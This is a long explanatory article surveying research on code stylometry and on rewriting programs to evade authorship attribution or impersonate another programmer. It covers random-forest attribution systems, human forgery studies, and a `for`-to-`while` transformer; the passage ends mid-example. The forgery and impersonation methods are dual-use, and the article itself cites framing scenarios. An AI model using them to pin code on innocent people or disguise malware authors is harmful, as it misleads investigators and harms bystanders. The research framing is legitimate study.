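# Evading source-code authorship attribution by rewriting code, and how far coding style can identify a programmer

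## How coding style can identify a programmer

Code stylometry measures habits of coding style to learn who wrote a program. Its main application is attribution, in which software compares a piece of source code with earlier work by a list of candidate authors and names the most likely one. Researchers have worked on this since the 1990s, and since 2015 they have had systems that can pick the right person out of more than a thousand contest programmers more than 90% of the time. Whether someone could deliberately make such a system name another person as the author of some code depends on what the system measures and how it uses those measurements to choose a name.

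### What there is to measure

Two programmers who solve the same problem rarely write the same code. *I still know it's you!* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) illustrates coding style with the function below, which computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

```cpp
int gcd(int a, int b) {
    if (b == 0)
        return a;
    return gcd(b, a % b);
}
```

Another programmer might write this instead:

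```cpp
int gcd(int a, int b)
{
  while (b)
  {
    int t = a % b;
    a = b;
    b = t;
  }
  return a;
}
```

Both functions return the same number for the same inputs. Any difference between them is potential evidence of authorship, and researchers sort these differences into layout, lexical and syntactic features.

**Layout features** describe how code is arranged on the page. The recursive version is indented by four spaces and puts the opening brace at the end of the line, while the loop version is indented by two and puts the brace on its own line. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) measured six such properties in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, including the ratio of whitespace to other characters and whether indented lines begin with tabs or spaces. Layout is trivial to fake, because a code formatter erases a programmer's layout habits in one pass. Quiring,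 Maier and Rieck (2019) note in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* that many editors normalise layout automatically.

**Lexical features** come from the tokens of a program, the words and symbols into which a compiler first splits the text. Counting a few of them already separates the two versions:

| Token | Recursive version | Loop version |
|---|---|---|
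| `int` | 3 | 4 |
| `return` | 2 | 1 |
| `if` | 1 | 0 |
| `while` | 0 | 1 |
| `gcd` | 2 | 1 |
| `t` | 0 | 2 |

Some lexical features are rates instead of counts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues divide the number of `if` statements by the file's length in characters and take the logarithm, so one `if` in the 85 characters of the recursive version gives ln(1/85), about −4.4. Other features measure how deeply the programmer nests loops and conditions, or the average length of a line. A name such as `gcd` is easy to change, but replacing `int` takes more care because the new type has to behave the same way.

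**Syntactic features** need an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree that represents the grammatical structure of a program. The body of the recursive function has this one, slightly simplified:

```
body
├── if
│   ├── ==
│   │   ├── b
│   │   └── 0
│   └── return
│       └── a
└── return
    └── call gcd
        ├── b
        └── %
            ├── a
            └── b
```

A system can compute the depth of such a tree, how often each type of node occurs, and which nodes sit directly beneath which others. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call a pair of connected nodes a node bigram, and they found these pairs to be the most discriminating features. The tree above contains the pair "return, call", which the loop version lacks. Reformatting the file doesn't change the tree, and renaming the variables changes only its leaves. Removing "return, call" requires restructuring the function without breaking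 the program.

### From a file to a name

An attribution system turns each file into a feature vector, a list of numbers with one entry per feature. The entry for `while` is 0 for the recursive function and 1 for the loop, another entry is the nesting depth, and the vector has thousands of entries in all. Formally, a map $\phi$ sends a program $x$ to a point $\phi(x)$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is the number of features. If each programmer has a stable coding style, files by the same programmer should map to nearby points.

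Raw counts give too much weight to words that everybody uses. The usual correction is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a weighting from document search that multiplies a term's count in one file by a factor that grows as the term gets rarer across the collection. Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification*, set that factor to $\log(|D|/DF)+1$, where $|D|$ is the number of files and $DF$ the number of files that contain the term. Take a collection of 1,000 files, and let all of them contain `int` while only 20 contain `gcd`. With natural logarithms, the recursive function then gets

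$$\texttt{int}: 3\times(\ln\tfrac{1000}{1000}+1)=3 \qquad \texttt{gcd}: 2\times(\ln\tfrac{1000}{20}+1)\approx 9.8$$

and the rarer word ends up with three times the weight of the commoner one, despite its lower count. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues weight some of their syntactic features in a similar way but leave out the logarithm, dividing the number of authors by the number who use the feature. A construct that one author in fifty uses then counts fifty times over.

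The vectors go to a classifier, a program that learns from files with known authors. For a new file $x$ it returns a confidence score $g_y(x)$ for every candidate $y$, and the system names the candidate with the highest one:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{y} g_y(x)$$

Suppose a classifier combines 300 smaller ones, each with one vote, and outputs the candidate with the most votes. Alice gets 60 votes, Bob gets 40, and the other 200 are spread over a few hundred people. The output is Alice, with a score of 0.20, which is her share of the votes and not the probability that she wrote the file. Someone who wants to change the output to Bob can do so by rewriting the file in a way that moves eleven votes from Alice to Bob.

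### Two systems and their results

Most research on fooling attribution has aimed at two systems, which differ in the features they use and in how they learn from them.

The 2015 system of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues draws on all three kinds of feature. To get syntax trees even from incomplete code, it relies on Joern, a parser that skips what it cannot resolve. For 250 programmers with nine files each, the result was close to 120,000 features, most of them zero in any given file. A vector like that invites error, since a rare word can single out one author by pure chance. So the researchers kept only features with positive information gain,

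$$IG(A, M_i) = H(A) - H(A \mid M_i),$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the author label (the uncertainty about who wrote the file) and $H(A \mid M_i)$ is the uncertainty left once the value of feature $M_i$ is known. Of the 120,000 features, 928 remained. About 44% of these were syntactic and 1% layout, with lexical features making up the rest.

The classifier is a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the feature vector, then votes for one candidate. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the files, and each test is chosen from a small random subset of the features, so the trees are less likely to all make the same mistake. The forest's confidence score for a candidate is the share of trees that vote for that candidate, as in the Alice and Bob example.

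In an experiment with 62 programmers, the random forest named the right author for 97.67% of files using all features, 88.89% without the syntactic features, and 96.06% with the syntactic features alone. Stunnix, an off-the-shelf obfuscator that renames identifiers and strips comments and spaces, changed accuracy among 20 programmers by about one percentage point. Tigress, a much heavier obfuscator that turns functions into interpreters for custom bytecode, cut accuracy from 95.91% to 67.22%, but the resulting code was unreadable and ran nine times slower.

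Abuhamad and colleagues' 2018 system splits a file into words without parsing it and counts single words, pairs and triples, weighted by TF-IDF. Because it uses only lexical features, the same procedure works on C, C++, Java and Python. The 2,500 most frequent terms feed a recurrent neural network, a type built for sequences, which is trained to tell programmers apart. On its own the network reached only 86.2% accuracy with 1,000 programmers, so the researchers removed its final layer and trained a 300-tree random forest on the 800 numbers produced by the layer before it. One of the distinctive terms they report is `cout`, the standard C++ command for printing, which only a small number of the contestants used.

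The original papers report these accuracies, meaning the share of test files for which the system named the true author:

| System | Candidates | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 250 | contest code, same nine tasks for everyone | 95.07% |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 250 | contest code, tasks from several years | 98.04% |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 1,600 | contest code, tasks from several years | 92.83% |
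| Abuhamad and colleagues | 1,600 | contest code | 96% |
| Abuhamad and colleagues | 8,903 | C++ contest code, seven files each | 92.3% |
| Abuhamad and colleagues | 745 | C code from GitHub | 94.38% |

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report 94% accuracy for 1,600 authors in their abstract and 92.83% in their comparison with earlier work, and later papers use both figures. Either was a large improvement on the largest earlier experiment in that comparison, which had 46 programmers and an accuracy of 67.2%.

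These results are now dated. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed that general-purpose language models can attribute code without any training on the candidate programmers, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports a similar ability for prose. The two older systems still matter because researchers have examined their weaknesses most closely.

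### Why the data come from a contest

Nearly all the numbers above come from Google Code Jam (GCJ), an international programming contest; the solutions used in the two papers date from 2008 to 2016. Contestants solved algorithmic problems under time limits over several elimination rounds, and Google judged their programs on hidden tests. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) surveyed 47 studies published between 2012 and 2025 and counted 25 that used Code Jam data.

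Testing attribution on programs that hundreds of people wrote for the same task prevents a classifier from relying on differences in what the programs do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of a shared project in which Bob writes the user interface and Alice the network code. A classifier could separate their files perfectly by telling interface code from network code, without learning anything about style.

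A second precaution is to split the data by task, because a classifier could otherwise recognise the solution to a familiar problem instead of the programmer's style. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on each programmer's solutions to eight problems and tested it on their solutions to a ninth, rotating until every problem had served as the test. Quiring and colleagues did the same with eight problems and 204 programmers. The contest also supplies test inputs for each problem, so an experimenter can check that a rewritten program still gives the right answers.

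In the 2015 results, accuracy for 250 programmers was three percentage points higher when their files came from a mixture of problems than when they had all solved the same nine. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suspect that in the mixed set the classifier also picked up properties of the problems. The same may be true of the GitHub result of Abuhamad and colleagues, who took code from repositories with a single contributor. Their design does not separate a programmer's style from the subject of the programmer's projects.

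Programming contestants are experienced volunteers who reuse personal macros and input routines from one problem to the next, which makes them unusually easy to tell apart. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (Yemets and Horváth, 2026) reports that a model that did well on Code Jam did no better than guessing on two large sets of student coursework.

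### When the author may not be on the list

Every accuracy in the table depends on the closed-world assumption that the true author is among the candidates. The highest-score rule builds in this assumption because it always names a candidate, even when the true author is not one of them.

In an open world, where the author may not be among the candidates, the system must be able to give no answer. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried a threshold on the confidence score. In a first run of 270 files with 30 candidates, all nine misclassifications scored under 15%, so they rejected anything below that. They then tested 420 files by 30 outsiders. The threshold rejected all of them, though the highest score was 14.7%. On 150 files by people who were on the list, it rejected two wrong answers and four right ones. This is encouraging, but a margin of 0.3 percentage points in one experiment is weak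 evidence for a general rule. The right threshold will also change with the number of candidates, because more candidates spread the votes more thinly.

Verification, unlike attribution, means deciding whether two pieces of code have the same author, or in practice whether a disputed file matches one person's known work. Horváth and colleagues note that forensic cases often depend on this question, yet few of the studies they surveyed address it on its own. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues treated it as a choice between two classes, one with eight solutions by a programmer they call Mallory and the other with one solution each by eight other people. They then tested files by Mallory and files by an outsider who appeared in neither class, and repeated this with 80 different sets of programmers. The system recognised all of Mallory's files, but it also attributed about 18% of the outsiders' files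 to Mallory, even though nobody was trying to frame anyone. The second figure matters more to someone under suspicion.

### Who wants to know, and who might interfere

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe several uses for identifying programmers by style, but stress that they tested only classification problems modelled on those uses. A university could look for students who hand in somebody else's work. Ordinary plagiarism checkers compare the text of two programs, so they miss a ghostwriter's fresh solution to a new assignment, but its style might still identify the ghostwriter. Malware investigators sometimes find source code or scripts on a machine after a break-in and want to connect them with a suspect. In a copyright dispute, two parties may both claim a program that one wrote for the other without a contract. Choosing between two people is the easiest case for a classifier, and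 the 2015 system made no errors on 60 pairs of programmers.

The same capability can expose people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention an Iranian programmer who was sentenced to death in 2012 for photo-sharing software that others had used on pornographic websites. Horlboge and colleagues are concerned with contributors to anti-censorship tools such as Tor, who may publish under a pseudonym while their earlier work is online under their real names. On 2 November 2023, more than 20 developers of anti-censorship software simultaneously removed it from public repositories, which Horlboge and colleagues interpret as a likely sign of concerted pressure. As of 2024, they knew of no reports that a government had used automated attribution against such developers.

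In each of these settings, somebody has a motive to tamper with style. A malware author wants their code to look like anyone else's. A party to a copyright dispute may want to rework the other side's program until it looks like their own, and a student and a ghostwriter can work together to disguise the ghostwriter's style. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues left resistance to such manipulation largely to future work. They did consider an opponent who pads a file with dummy code in another programmer's style, and judged this possible but "trivial to resolve" once an analyst checks the decision. That is a fair answer to dummy code, which an analyst can see, but it does not cover an opponent who changes only the working parts of the program, for example by replacing a `for` with a `while` or a `cout` with a `printf`, and leaves a file that any competent programmer might have written.

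## Hiding an author, blaming another, and forgeries made by hand

Someone who rewrites a program to mislead an attribution system has one of two goals. Evasion succeeds if the system names anyone except the true author. Impersonation succeeds only if it names one person whom the attacker chose beforehand. Write $x$ for the original program, $x'$ for the rewritten one and $y_s$ for the true author. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*, start from a program that the system attributes correctly, so $f(x)=y_s$, and define the goals as

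$$\text{evasion: } f(x') \neq y_s \qquad\qquad \text{impersonation: } f(x') = y_t \ \text{ for a chosen } y_t \neq y_s$$

The starting condition matters, because without it the system's own mistakes would count as the attacker's successes.

Every successful impersonation is also an evasion, but impersonation usually takes more work. In the earlier example, where Alice has 60 votes and Bob has 40, evasion requires changing eleven votes. To blame Carol, who has one vote, the attacker has to put her ahead of both Alice and Bob. At least 34 trees must switch their votes to Carol, for example 27 from Alice and 7 from Bob.

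### Who would want this, and who gets hurt

Developers whose government objects to their software have a sympathetic reason to evade attribution. McKnight and Goldberg (2018) give several examples in *Style Counsel*. In 2015 the pseudonymous developer of Shadowsocks, a proxy that people in China use to get around the national firewall, reported that police had asked for the code to be removed from GitHub. The developer of GoAgent, a similar tool, deleted its code the same month. McKnight and Goldberg don't suggest that coding style exposed either developer, but, like Horlboge and colleagues, they worry that it could unmask developers who use pseudonyms.

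Imitating another programmer's style could also help an attacker avoid suspicion or frame someone. Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, imagine an attacker who steals an established open-source contributor's login and adds a vulnerability in that contributor's style to avoid suspicion. They also imagine someone who writes banned software and makes it look like a colleague's work. Matyukhina, Stakhanova and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Authorship Attribution in Open-Source Projects*, describe an exploit writer who imitates a developer's public GitHub code so that the police trace the malware to the wrong person. The survey *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021) reports that hacking groups already plant false clues that point to other groups.

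Evasion can also hurt bystanders. The system still attributes the code to somebody, so a successful evasion points to an innocent person, though not one the attacker chose. A wrong attribution also doesn't make the real author anonymous, and Horlboge and colleagues treat anonymity as a separate problem.

An attacker may disguise their own code or edit a third person's program to look like the victim's. This difference matters for the experiments below, because people who disguise their own code first have to notice their own habits.

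### What the attacker can see

Most research assumes black-box access. Quiring and colleagues let the attacker submit any file and see the predicted author and every candidate's confidence score, but not the training data, features or learning algorithm. The scores help a lot because they show whether a rewrite is working before the predicted name changes. If a rewrite lowers Alice's score from 60 votes to 52, the attacker can keep it and try another change. An attacker who sees only names would get "Alice" both times and couldn't tell that the rewrite had helped.

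Li and colleagues assume the attacker gets only author names. Their attack uses no feedback. It compares the attacker's program with the target's files on 23 style attributes, such as the choice between `for` and `while`, and changes the attributes that differ.

Impersonation also depends on how much of the victim's code the attacker has. Quiring and colleagues test one attacker who has none and can only guess at the victim's favourite variable names and custom types, and another who has two files by the victim. They keep both files out of the system's training and test data.

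Sometimes the attacker can't query the system. An investigator is unlikely to let suspects use a private system, so this may be the most realistic case for someone planning to frame a colleague. The attacker can still train a substitute model on public code, rewrite the program until the substitute attributes it to the wrong person, and hope that the real system makes the same mistake. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers*, built an evasion method this way because they thought it impractical to require access to the system's scores. At the other extreme, *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) also considers an attacker who knows everything about the system, including how its makers trained it.

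### Which rewrites count

Misleading an attribution system would be easy if any change were allowed, because an attacker could replace the program with one of Bob's. Quiring and colleagues therefore require the rewritten program to give the same output as the original for the same input. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do this, so they try to design each individual rewrite to preserve the output. The rewritten program must also be correct, readable code that a developer might plausibly have written, which excludes junk code and odd syntax. They also forbid changes to layout, since an attack that worked by reindenting a file would be a weak test of the rest of the system.

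These constraints exclude two shortcuts. The first is pasting in blocks of the victim's published code. This may well raise the victim's score, but anyone who searches for the pasted lines can find their source, and code that does nothing in its new program looks out of place. The second is running an obfuscator, whose effects are obvious to a reader. Obfuscation can move a program away from Alice's style but not towards Bob's, so the attacker may evade attribution but can't choose who gets blamed.

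### Twenty-eight programmers try to forge

Experiments on imitating prose style came before studies of imitated code. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment in which participants read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and then described their own day in that style. Two of the attribution methods attributed these passages to McCarthy about half the time, though a 2022 replication suggested that the effect was somewhat exaggerated.

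Simko and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for C and C++. They recruited 28 programmers with no training in forgery, including 16 professionals and 10 students. Each participant compared programs by two Code Jam contestants who had solved the same problems, and practised telling the two apart on ten new files. The participants then edited one contestant's program until they thought any classifier, human or machine, would attribute it to the other contestant. Only after that could they test the result against the actual system and keep editing.

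The system was the 2015 random forest of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, and the researchers gave it several advantages. The targets were the five contestants with the most code, about 43 files each, and participants knew nothing about the forest's features on their first attempt. On untouched code, the forest made no errors with five candidates and had a precision of 82.3% with fifty.

Feedback from the system didn't help participants much. Their first attempts, made without it, succeeded at impersonation 61.1% of the time and at evasion 73.3% of the time, averaged over forests with 5, 20 and 50 candidates. After they tested and revised their work, the rates were 70.0% and 80.0%. When the researchers put the unedited originals of the forged files back into the training data, the final rates fell only to 65.6% and 73.3%.

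The sample is small. Simko and colleagues report 27 usable forgeries, but their percentages correspond to whole numbers of forgeries only if there were 30 attempts per forest. They also observe that forgery gets easier with more candidates, as impersonation rose from 66.6% with five to 73.3% with fifty. With 30 attempts, that is a difference of two forgeries, which is no evidence of a trend. Still, ordinary programmers fooled a leading classifier more often than not. The classifier was from 2015, though, and *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuned language models hold up substantially better against rewritten code than earlier neural systems.

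What the forgers did was mostly simple:

| Edit | Forgers who made it | Times made |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | 25 | 168 |
| Copied whole lines from the target's other programs | 23 | 113 |
| Changed which libraries the program imports | 22 | 53 |
| Changed indentation | 19 | 1,024 |
| Moved variable declarations | 19 | 85 |
| Swapped a library call for an equivalent one | 17 | 67 |
| Changed the type of a loop | 12 | 48 |

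Simko and colleagues call an edit local if it would leave a pseudocode description of the program unchanged. Replacing a `for` with a `while` is local, but turning the recursive `gcd` function from the previous section into the loop version would not be. Nearly all the successful forgeries consisted of local edits. One participant, however, broke up a dense function and moved its repeated logic into a new helper, and said this required understanding more about the code than its style.

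Local edits worked because the system relied on local evidence. In the forest with five candidates, 55% of the features contained a variable name, a macro, a literal value or a call to a library function, all of which a forger can change without understanding the algorithm. On average, only 23.5% of the features in a forgery had the same value as in the original. The maximum depth of the syntax tree was one of only two features that stayed the same in every forgery. It is not hard to change, but the forgers had no reason to change it.

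Copying lines was the second most common method, although the rules of Quiring and colleagues would exclude it. The 70% success rate therefore applies to people who were free to copy the target's own code. Simko and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which a system could check which parts of a program can run and treat the rest differently.

### Can people spot a forgery?

For the second study, Simko and colleagues recruited 21 other programmers, mostly students, and had them learn the style of one contestant, X. The participants then judged whether X had written each of 12 new programs, of which four were by X, four were forgeries of X, and four were by other people. They were right about 92.7% of the genuine programs but mistook 56.6% of the forgeries for X's work, about the rate expected from guessing.

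The researchers then revealed that some of the programs might be forgeries and had the participants label the same 12 again, with "forgery of X" as an additional option. This time the forgeries fooled them 23.7% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because both "not X" and "forgery of X" counted as correct answers for a forgery, so a person labelling at random would have been fooled by a third of them instead of half. The participants went from slightly worse than chance before the warning to about ten percentage points better than chance after it. The warning also made them more suspicious of genuine programs, and their accuracy on those dropped to 76.2%. In a last task, they saw a genuine program and a forgery that solved the same problem side by side, and did no better than chance at picking the forgery.

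The successful analysts looked at how a feature was used, while the unsuccessful ones tended to check only whether it was present. One contestant liked to name variables with bare underscores, but only in very short functions. One analyst caught a forgery because the underscores appeared in a long loop and because the program imported an assertion library but made no assertions. Others rejected genuine programs because a pair of braces was missing. Some of the correct detections may have been too easy, because the researchers had run a formatter over the training examples but not over the forgeries, so stray spacing could reveal a forgery.

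People and classifiers sometimes missed different forgeries, so a human check could catch some that a classifier misses, though with more false accusations of forgery.

### Advice from a random forest

Simko's forgers had to guess which habits mattered. Style Counsel, a plugin for the programming environment Eclipse, uses a classifier to identify them and gives the user a list of changes. McKnight and Goldberg built it for open-source developers who want to hide their authorship, but it always steers them towards the style of one specific other person. If Alice changes her program just enough that one classifier no longer attributes it to her, the program is still close to the boundary between her style and similar ones. Another classifier, trained on slightly different data, may place that boundary elsewhere and attribute the program to her again.

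The method uses the fact that a decision tree is a set of explicit rules. Each path from the top of a tree to a vote for Carol is a list of conditions on features, and a program that meets all of them gets that tree's vote. Take the share of a program's loops that are `while` loops. Suppose the paths to Carol in different trees require this share to be at least 0.3, at least 0.4 and below 0.8. Any value from 0.4 up to 0.8 satisfies all three, so a user whose share is 0.1 should use more `while` loops. In general, if $\Gamma$ is the set of lower limits for a feature and $\Lambda$ the set of upper limits, the target range is

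$$[\max \Gamma,\ \min \Lambda)$$

Sometimes the limits conflict. If a fourth tree required a share of at least 0.9, no value would meet every condition, and the algorithm would have to drop one. A path is useless once one of its conditions fails, so the algorithm discards the whole path. Where it can, it does this in trees that have another path to Carol, to keep as many votes as possible within reach.

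Ranges that make sense one at a time may be impossible to combine in a real program. McKnight's thesis *StyleCounsel* (2018) avoids this problem by using only paths that lead to one particular file Carol wrote. That file satisfies all the conditions at once, so they must be compatible. However, the method can't use about 37% of the trees, because their training samples didn't include that file. The plugin repeats the calculation for other files by Carol and recommends the one that would require the fewest changes.

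McKnight and Goldberg tested the recommendations on 1,261 C repositories by 525 GitHub authors. They altered feature vectors according to the advice and measured the target's confidence score. The score was close to that of a real file by the target when they used the same forest, and markedly lower when they used a second forest trained on the same data. The second result is more realistic, since a person in hiding won't have the analyst's exact classifier. But the researchers changed only the feature vectors in this test and never had to turn those changes into working code.

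For that they had a pilot study with three programmers from their own laboratory. Each tried to imitate one author by hand and then a different author with the plugin, with a limit of one hour for the assisted attempt. The percentages are shares of the forest's votes for the participant, and in the last column for the target:

| Participant | Before editing | After editing by hand | After using Style Counsel | Target's score with Style Counsel |
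|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 67% | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| P2 | 65% | 31% | 5% | 2% |
| P3 | 66% | 4% | 11% | 1% |

All three participants evaded attribution with the plugin, but only P3 did so by hand. Nobody managed to impersonate another author with either method. Three people can't settle much, and since everyone edited by hand first, practice may explain some of the plugin's advantage. The participants' comments are more useful than the scores. P1 found the suggestions hard to interpret and had to work out which ones were feasible. P2 was afraid of breaking the program and mostly changed comments and text strings, so the comments "ended up looking very strange".

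The underlying attribution system was also weak, naming the right author for only about 13% of files. This was partly because McKnight and Goldberg had designed it not to use indentation or specific words, and partly because GitHub is a messy source of code. McKnight inspected 25 of the repositories that the system got entirely wrong and judged that 22 contained shared, copied or generated code, or other people's libraries.

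### Imitating open-source authors

Matyukhina and colleagues replaced the human editor with a fixed list of edits. The list covers comments, brace styles, spacing, blank lines, names, loops and conditionals. To imitate a victim, their algorithm applies each edit to sample programs by the attacker and measures how close the result comes to the victim's programs, using the cosine similarity of the feature vectors:

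$$\cos(\vec{s},\vec{t}) = \frac{\vec{s}\cdot\vec{t}}{\lVert\vec{s}\rVert\,\lVert\vec{t}\rVert}$$

The attack keeps the edit with the highest similarity at each level of the code, from layout to control flow. The attacker does this once per victim and can then apply the chosen edits to any program.

They tested the attack on Java code by 62 contest programmers and 62 GitHub authors, letting every author in each group impersonate every other. An attacker counted as successful against a victim only if the system attributed all of the attacker's files to that victim. This is a strict rule, but the success rates on the GitHub authors were high:

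| Features the system uses | Accuracy on untouched code | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|
| 56 measures of layout and wording | 67.25% | 40.86% |
| Layout, lexical and syntactic features of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 80.92% | 68.1% |
| Sequences of four characters | 80.23% | 97.85% |
| Sequences of tokens | 69.56% | 100% |

The least accurate system was the hardest to fool, because the edits could change only 32 of its 56 measures. The others depended on things like the data types in the program. Systems that look at sequences of text failed badly because one of the edits replaces the attacker's names with the victim's. Another edit copies the victim's comments, and others change braces and spacing. Quiring and colleagues forbid all of these edits, so the percentages aren't comparable with theirs.

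For evasion, Matyukhina and colleagues reversed the procedure and chose the edits that made a program least like its author's other work. Attribution accuracy with the 2015 features fell from 80.92% to 27.96% on GitHub code and from 97.31% to 39.43% on contest code. When they added control-flow flattening, which rearranges a program's blocks so that the code's structure no longer shows the order of execution, accuracy fell to zero. They consider flattened code readable, and it may be, but few people write that way, so a reader would have good reason to ask why the code was flattened.

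These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that the obfuscator Stunnix barely affected the same features. Matyukhina and colleagues suggest the results differ because the 2015 experiment had only 20 candidates and trained its classifier on obfuscated code. They trained their own classifier on unmodified code, as an investigator would after collecting a suspect's public work without expecting tampering.

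### The cost of doing it by hand

A manual forgery covers one file. In pilot sessions, Simko and colleagues found that participants lost interest after making many tedious changes to spacing and braces, so they standardised the layout before the real study. They still had to discard two of the 29 attempts because the edited program no longer did what the original did. Contest programs are also short. The GitHub files that Matyukhina and colleagues collected averaged 303 lines, four times as long as their contest files, and a developer who wants to hide a whole project has to disguise many such files without breaking any of them.

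Style Counsel shows users what to change but leaves them to edit the code themselves, at the risk of introducing a bug. Matyukhina and colleagues avoid manual editing by using a fixed list of changes, but they choose changes by similarity to the victim's code, without considering how the attribution system responds. To work at scale, an attacker would need rewrites that a program can apply safely on its own and a way to pick the combination that changes the attributed author. Automatic attacks of this kind now reach impersonation rates of 66% to 88%, according to *SHIELD* (2025).

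## Rewriting code without changing what it does

Quiring and colleagues wrote 36 small programs, called transformers, that each make one kind of change to a C or C++ file. One turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and another swaps one output command for an equivalent one. Each run changes one place in the file, so if there are five `for` loops, the transformer picks one pseudo-randomly. The attack can run it again if one change isn't enough. A search procedure, which the next section explains, decides which transformers to run and in what order.

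### What a transformer needs to know

Plain search-and-replace can't safely rewrite code, because replacing `i` with `k` throughout a file, for example, would also turn `if` into `kf`. Quiring and colleagues therefore built their transformers on Clang, the front end of a C and C++ compiler. Clang parses the source text, works out the type of every expression, and can write the modified program back out as source code. It generally needs complete code, unlike the Joern parser in the 2015 attribution system, but anyone disguising a working program has complete code.

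Every transformer uses the abstract syntax tree, which shows where a loop or a function begins and ends. Many rewrites need to know more than that. Take this fragment:

```cpp
int x = 1;
if (late)
    x = 5;
cout << x;
```

A control-flow graph (CFG) shows which statement can run after which. Here the test leads either to `x = 5` or straight to the output line. Quiring and colleagues extend the graph with use-define chains, which link each use of a variable to the assignments that may have set its value. The `x` in the last line is linked to both `x = 1` and `x = 5`, because its value depends on `late`. A declaration-reference mapping links the declaration `int x` to every later read or write of `x`. A transformer needs only this mapping to rename `x`, but to move part of the fragment into a separate function it also needs the chains, which show what values must be passed in and out.

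The 36 transformers fall into five families:

| Family | Transformers | Used besides the syntax tree | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | control-flow graph, use-define chains | `for` to `while` and back; moving a block into its own function |
| Declaration | 14 | declaration-reference mapping | `int` to `long`; C++ string to character array; deleting unused variables |
| API | 9 | control-flow graph, declaration-reference mapping | `cout` to `printf`; reading from a file instead of standard input |
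| Template | 4 | declaration-reference mapping | renaming variables; adding the victim's usual includes |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | nothing | adding or removing braces; ending `main` with `return 0` |

API (application programming interface) here means the library functions a program calls. Each direction of a rewrite counts as a separate transformer in the total, so turning a string into a character array and turning it back count as two.

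One of the control transformers always moves the deepest block of the syntax tree into a new function. This tends to reduce the tree's maximum depth, a feature that Simko's human forgers never changed. Another splits a compound condition, so that `if (a && b)` becomes one `if` inside another. Splitting `||` takes more care, because two separate `if` statements with the same body would run that body twice when both conditions hold.

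The template transformers copy variable names, includes, global declarations, and typedefs (which give an existing type a new name) from samples of the victim's code. Without a sample, they use common choices from the 2016 Code Jam, such as `i` and `j` for loop variables. Adding an include that the program doesn't need seems to conflict with the rule against junk code, although contest programs often start with a stock list of includes.

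Even transformations in the miscellaneous family could change what a program does. One transformer deletes braces that enclose a single statement, since they usually have no effect. But deleting them from `if (a) { if (b) f(); } else g();` would attach the `else` to the inner `if`, so the program would call `g` when `a` is true and `b` is false, instead of when `a` is false.

### From `for` to `while`

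This loop adds up the positive numbers in an array:

```cpp
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0)
        continue;
    total += a[i];
}
```

The obvious conversion declares `i` before the loop and puts `i++` at the end of the body. It works until the array contains a negative number. Then `continue` skips the rest of the body, including the `i++`, and the program tests the same number forever. In the C++ standard's chapter *Statements*, the definition of a `for` loop is an equivalent `while` loop with an exception for exactly this case: a `continue` in a `for` loop still runs the increment before the next test. A correct conversion therefore has to put a copy of the increment in front of the `continue`:

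```cpp
int total = 0;
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) {
        i++;
        continue;
    }
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

The control-flow graph shows where the copies of `i++` belong. In the original, an edge runs from `continue` to `i++`, and the rewritten program must keep that edge. A `continue` inside a nested loop needs no copy, because it only starts the next iteration of that loop. A `break` needs none either, because it skips the increment in both `for` and `while` loops.

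The conversion also extends the scope of `i` from the loop to the rest of the surrounding block. If that block contains a second loop with its own `int i`, converting both declares `i` twice in the same scope, and the program won't compile. The transformer could wrap each loop in an extra pair of braces, which is safe but looks strange, or rename one of the variables.

Here is what the conversion does to some of the features from the 2015 system:

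| Feature | `for` version | `while` version |
|---|---|---|
| Count of `for` | 1 | 0 |
| Count of `while` | 0 | 1 |
| Count of `i` | 5 | 6 |
| Count of `if` | 1 | 1 |
| Length in characters | 101 | 128 |
| Log of `if` count over length | −4.62 | −4.85 |
| Nesting depth of control statements | 2 | 2 |

The rewrite did not change the `if` statement's condition, but it made the file longer, which changed the rate of `if` statements and every other feature that the system divides by file length. The syntax tree also lost the `for` node and every pair of nodes containing it, and gained pairs such as "while, <". The new braces put a block between `if` and `continue`, so the pair "if, continue" disappeared too.

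In C++, `while (i < n)` can always be rewritten as `for (; i < n; )`, but few programmers would write that. A plausible `for` loop requires finding the statement that acts as the increment and moving it into the loop's header, where it will run even after a `continue` that used to skip it.

### From a loop body to a function

The function below returns the position at which a running total first exceeds a limit, or −1 if it never does:

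```cpp
int first_over(int a[], int n, int limit) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        sum += a[i];
        if (sum > limit)
            return i;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

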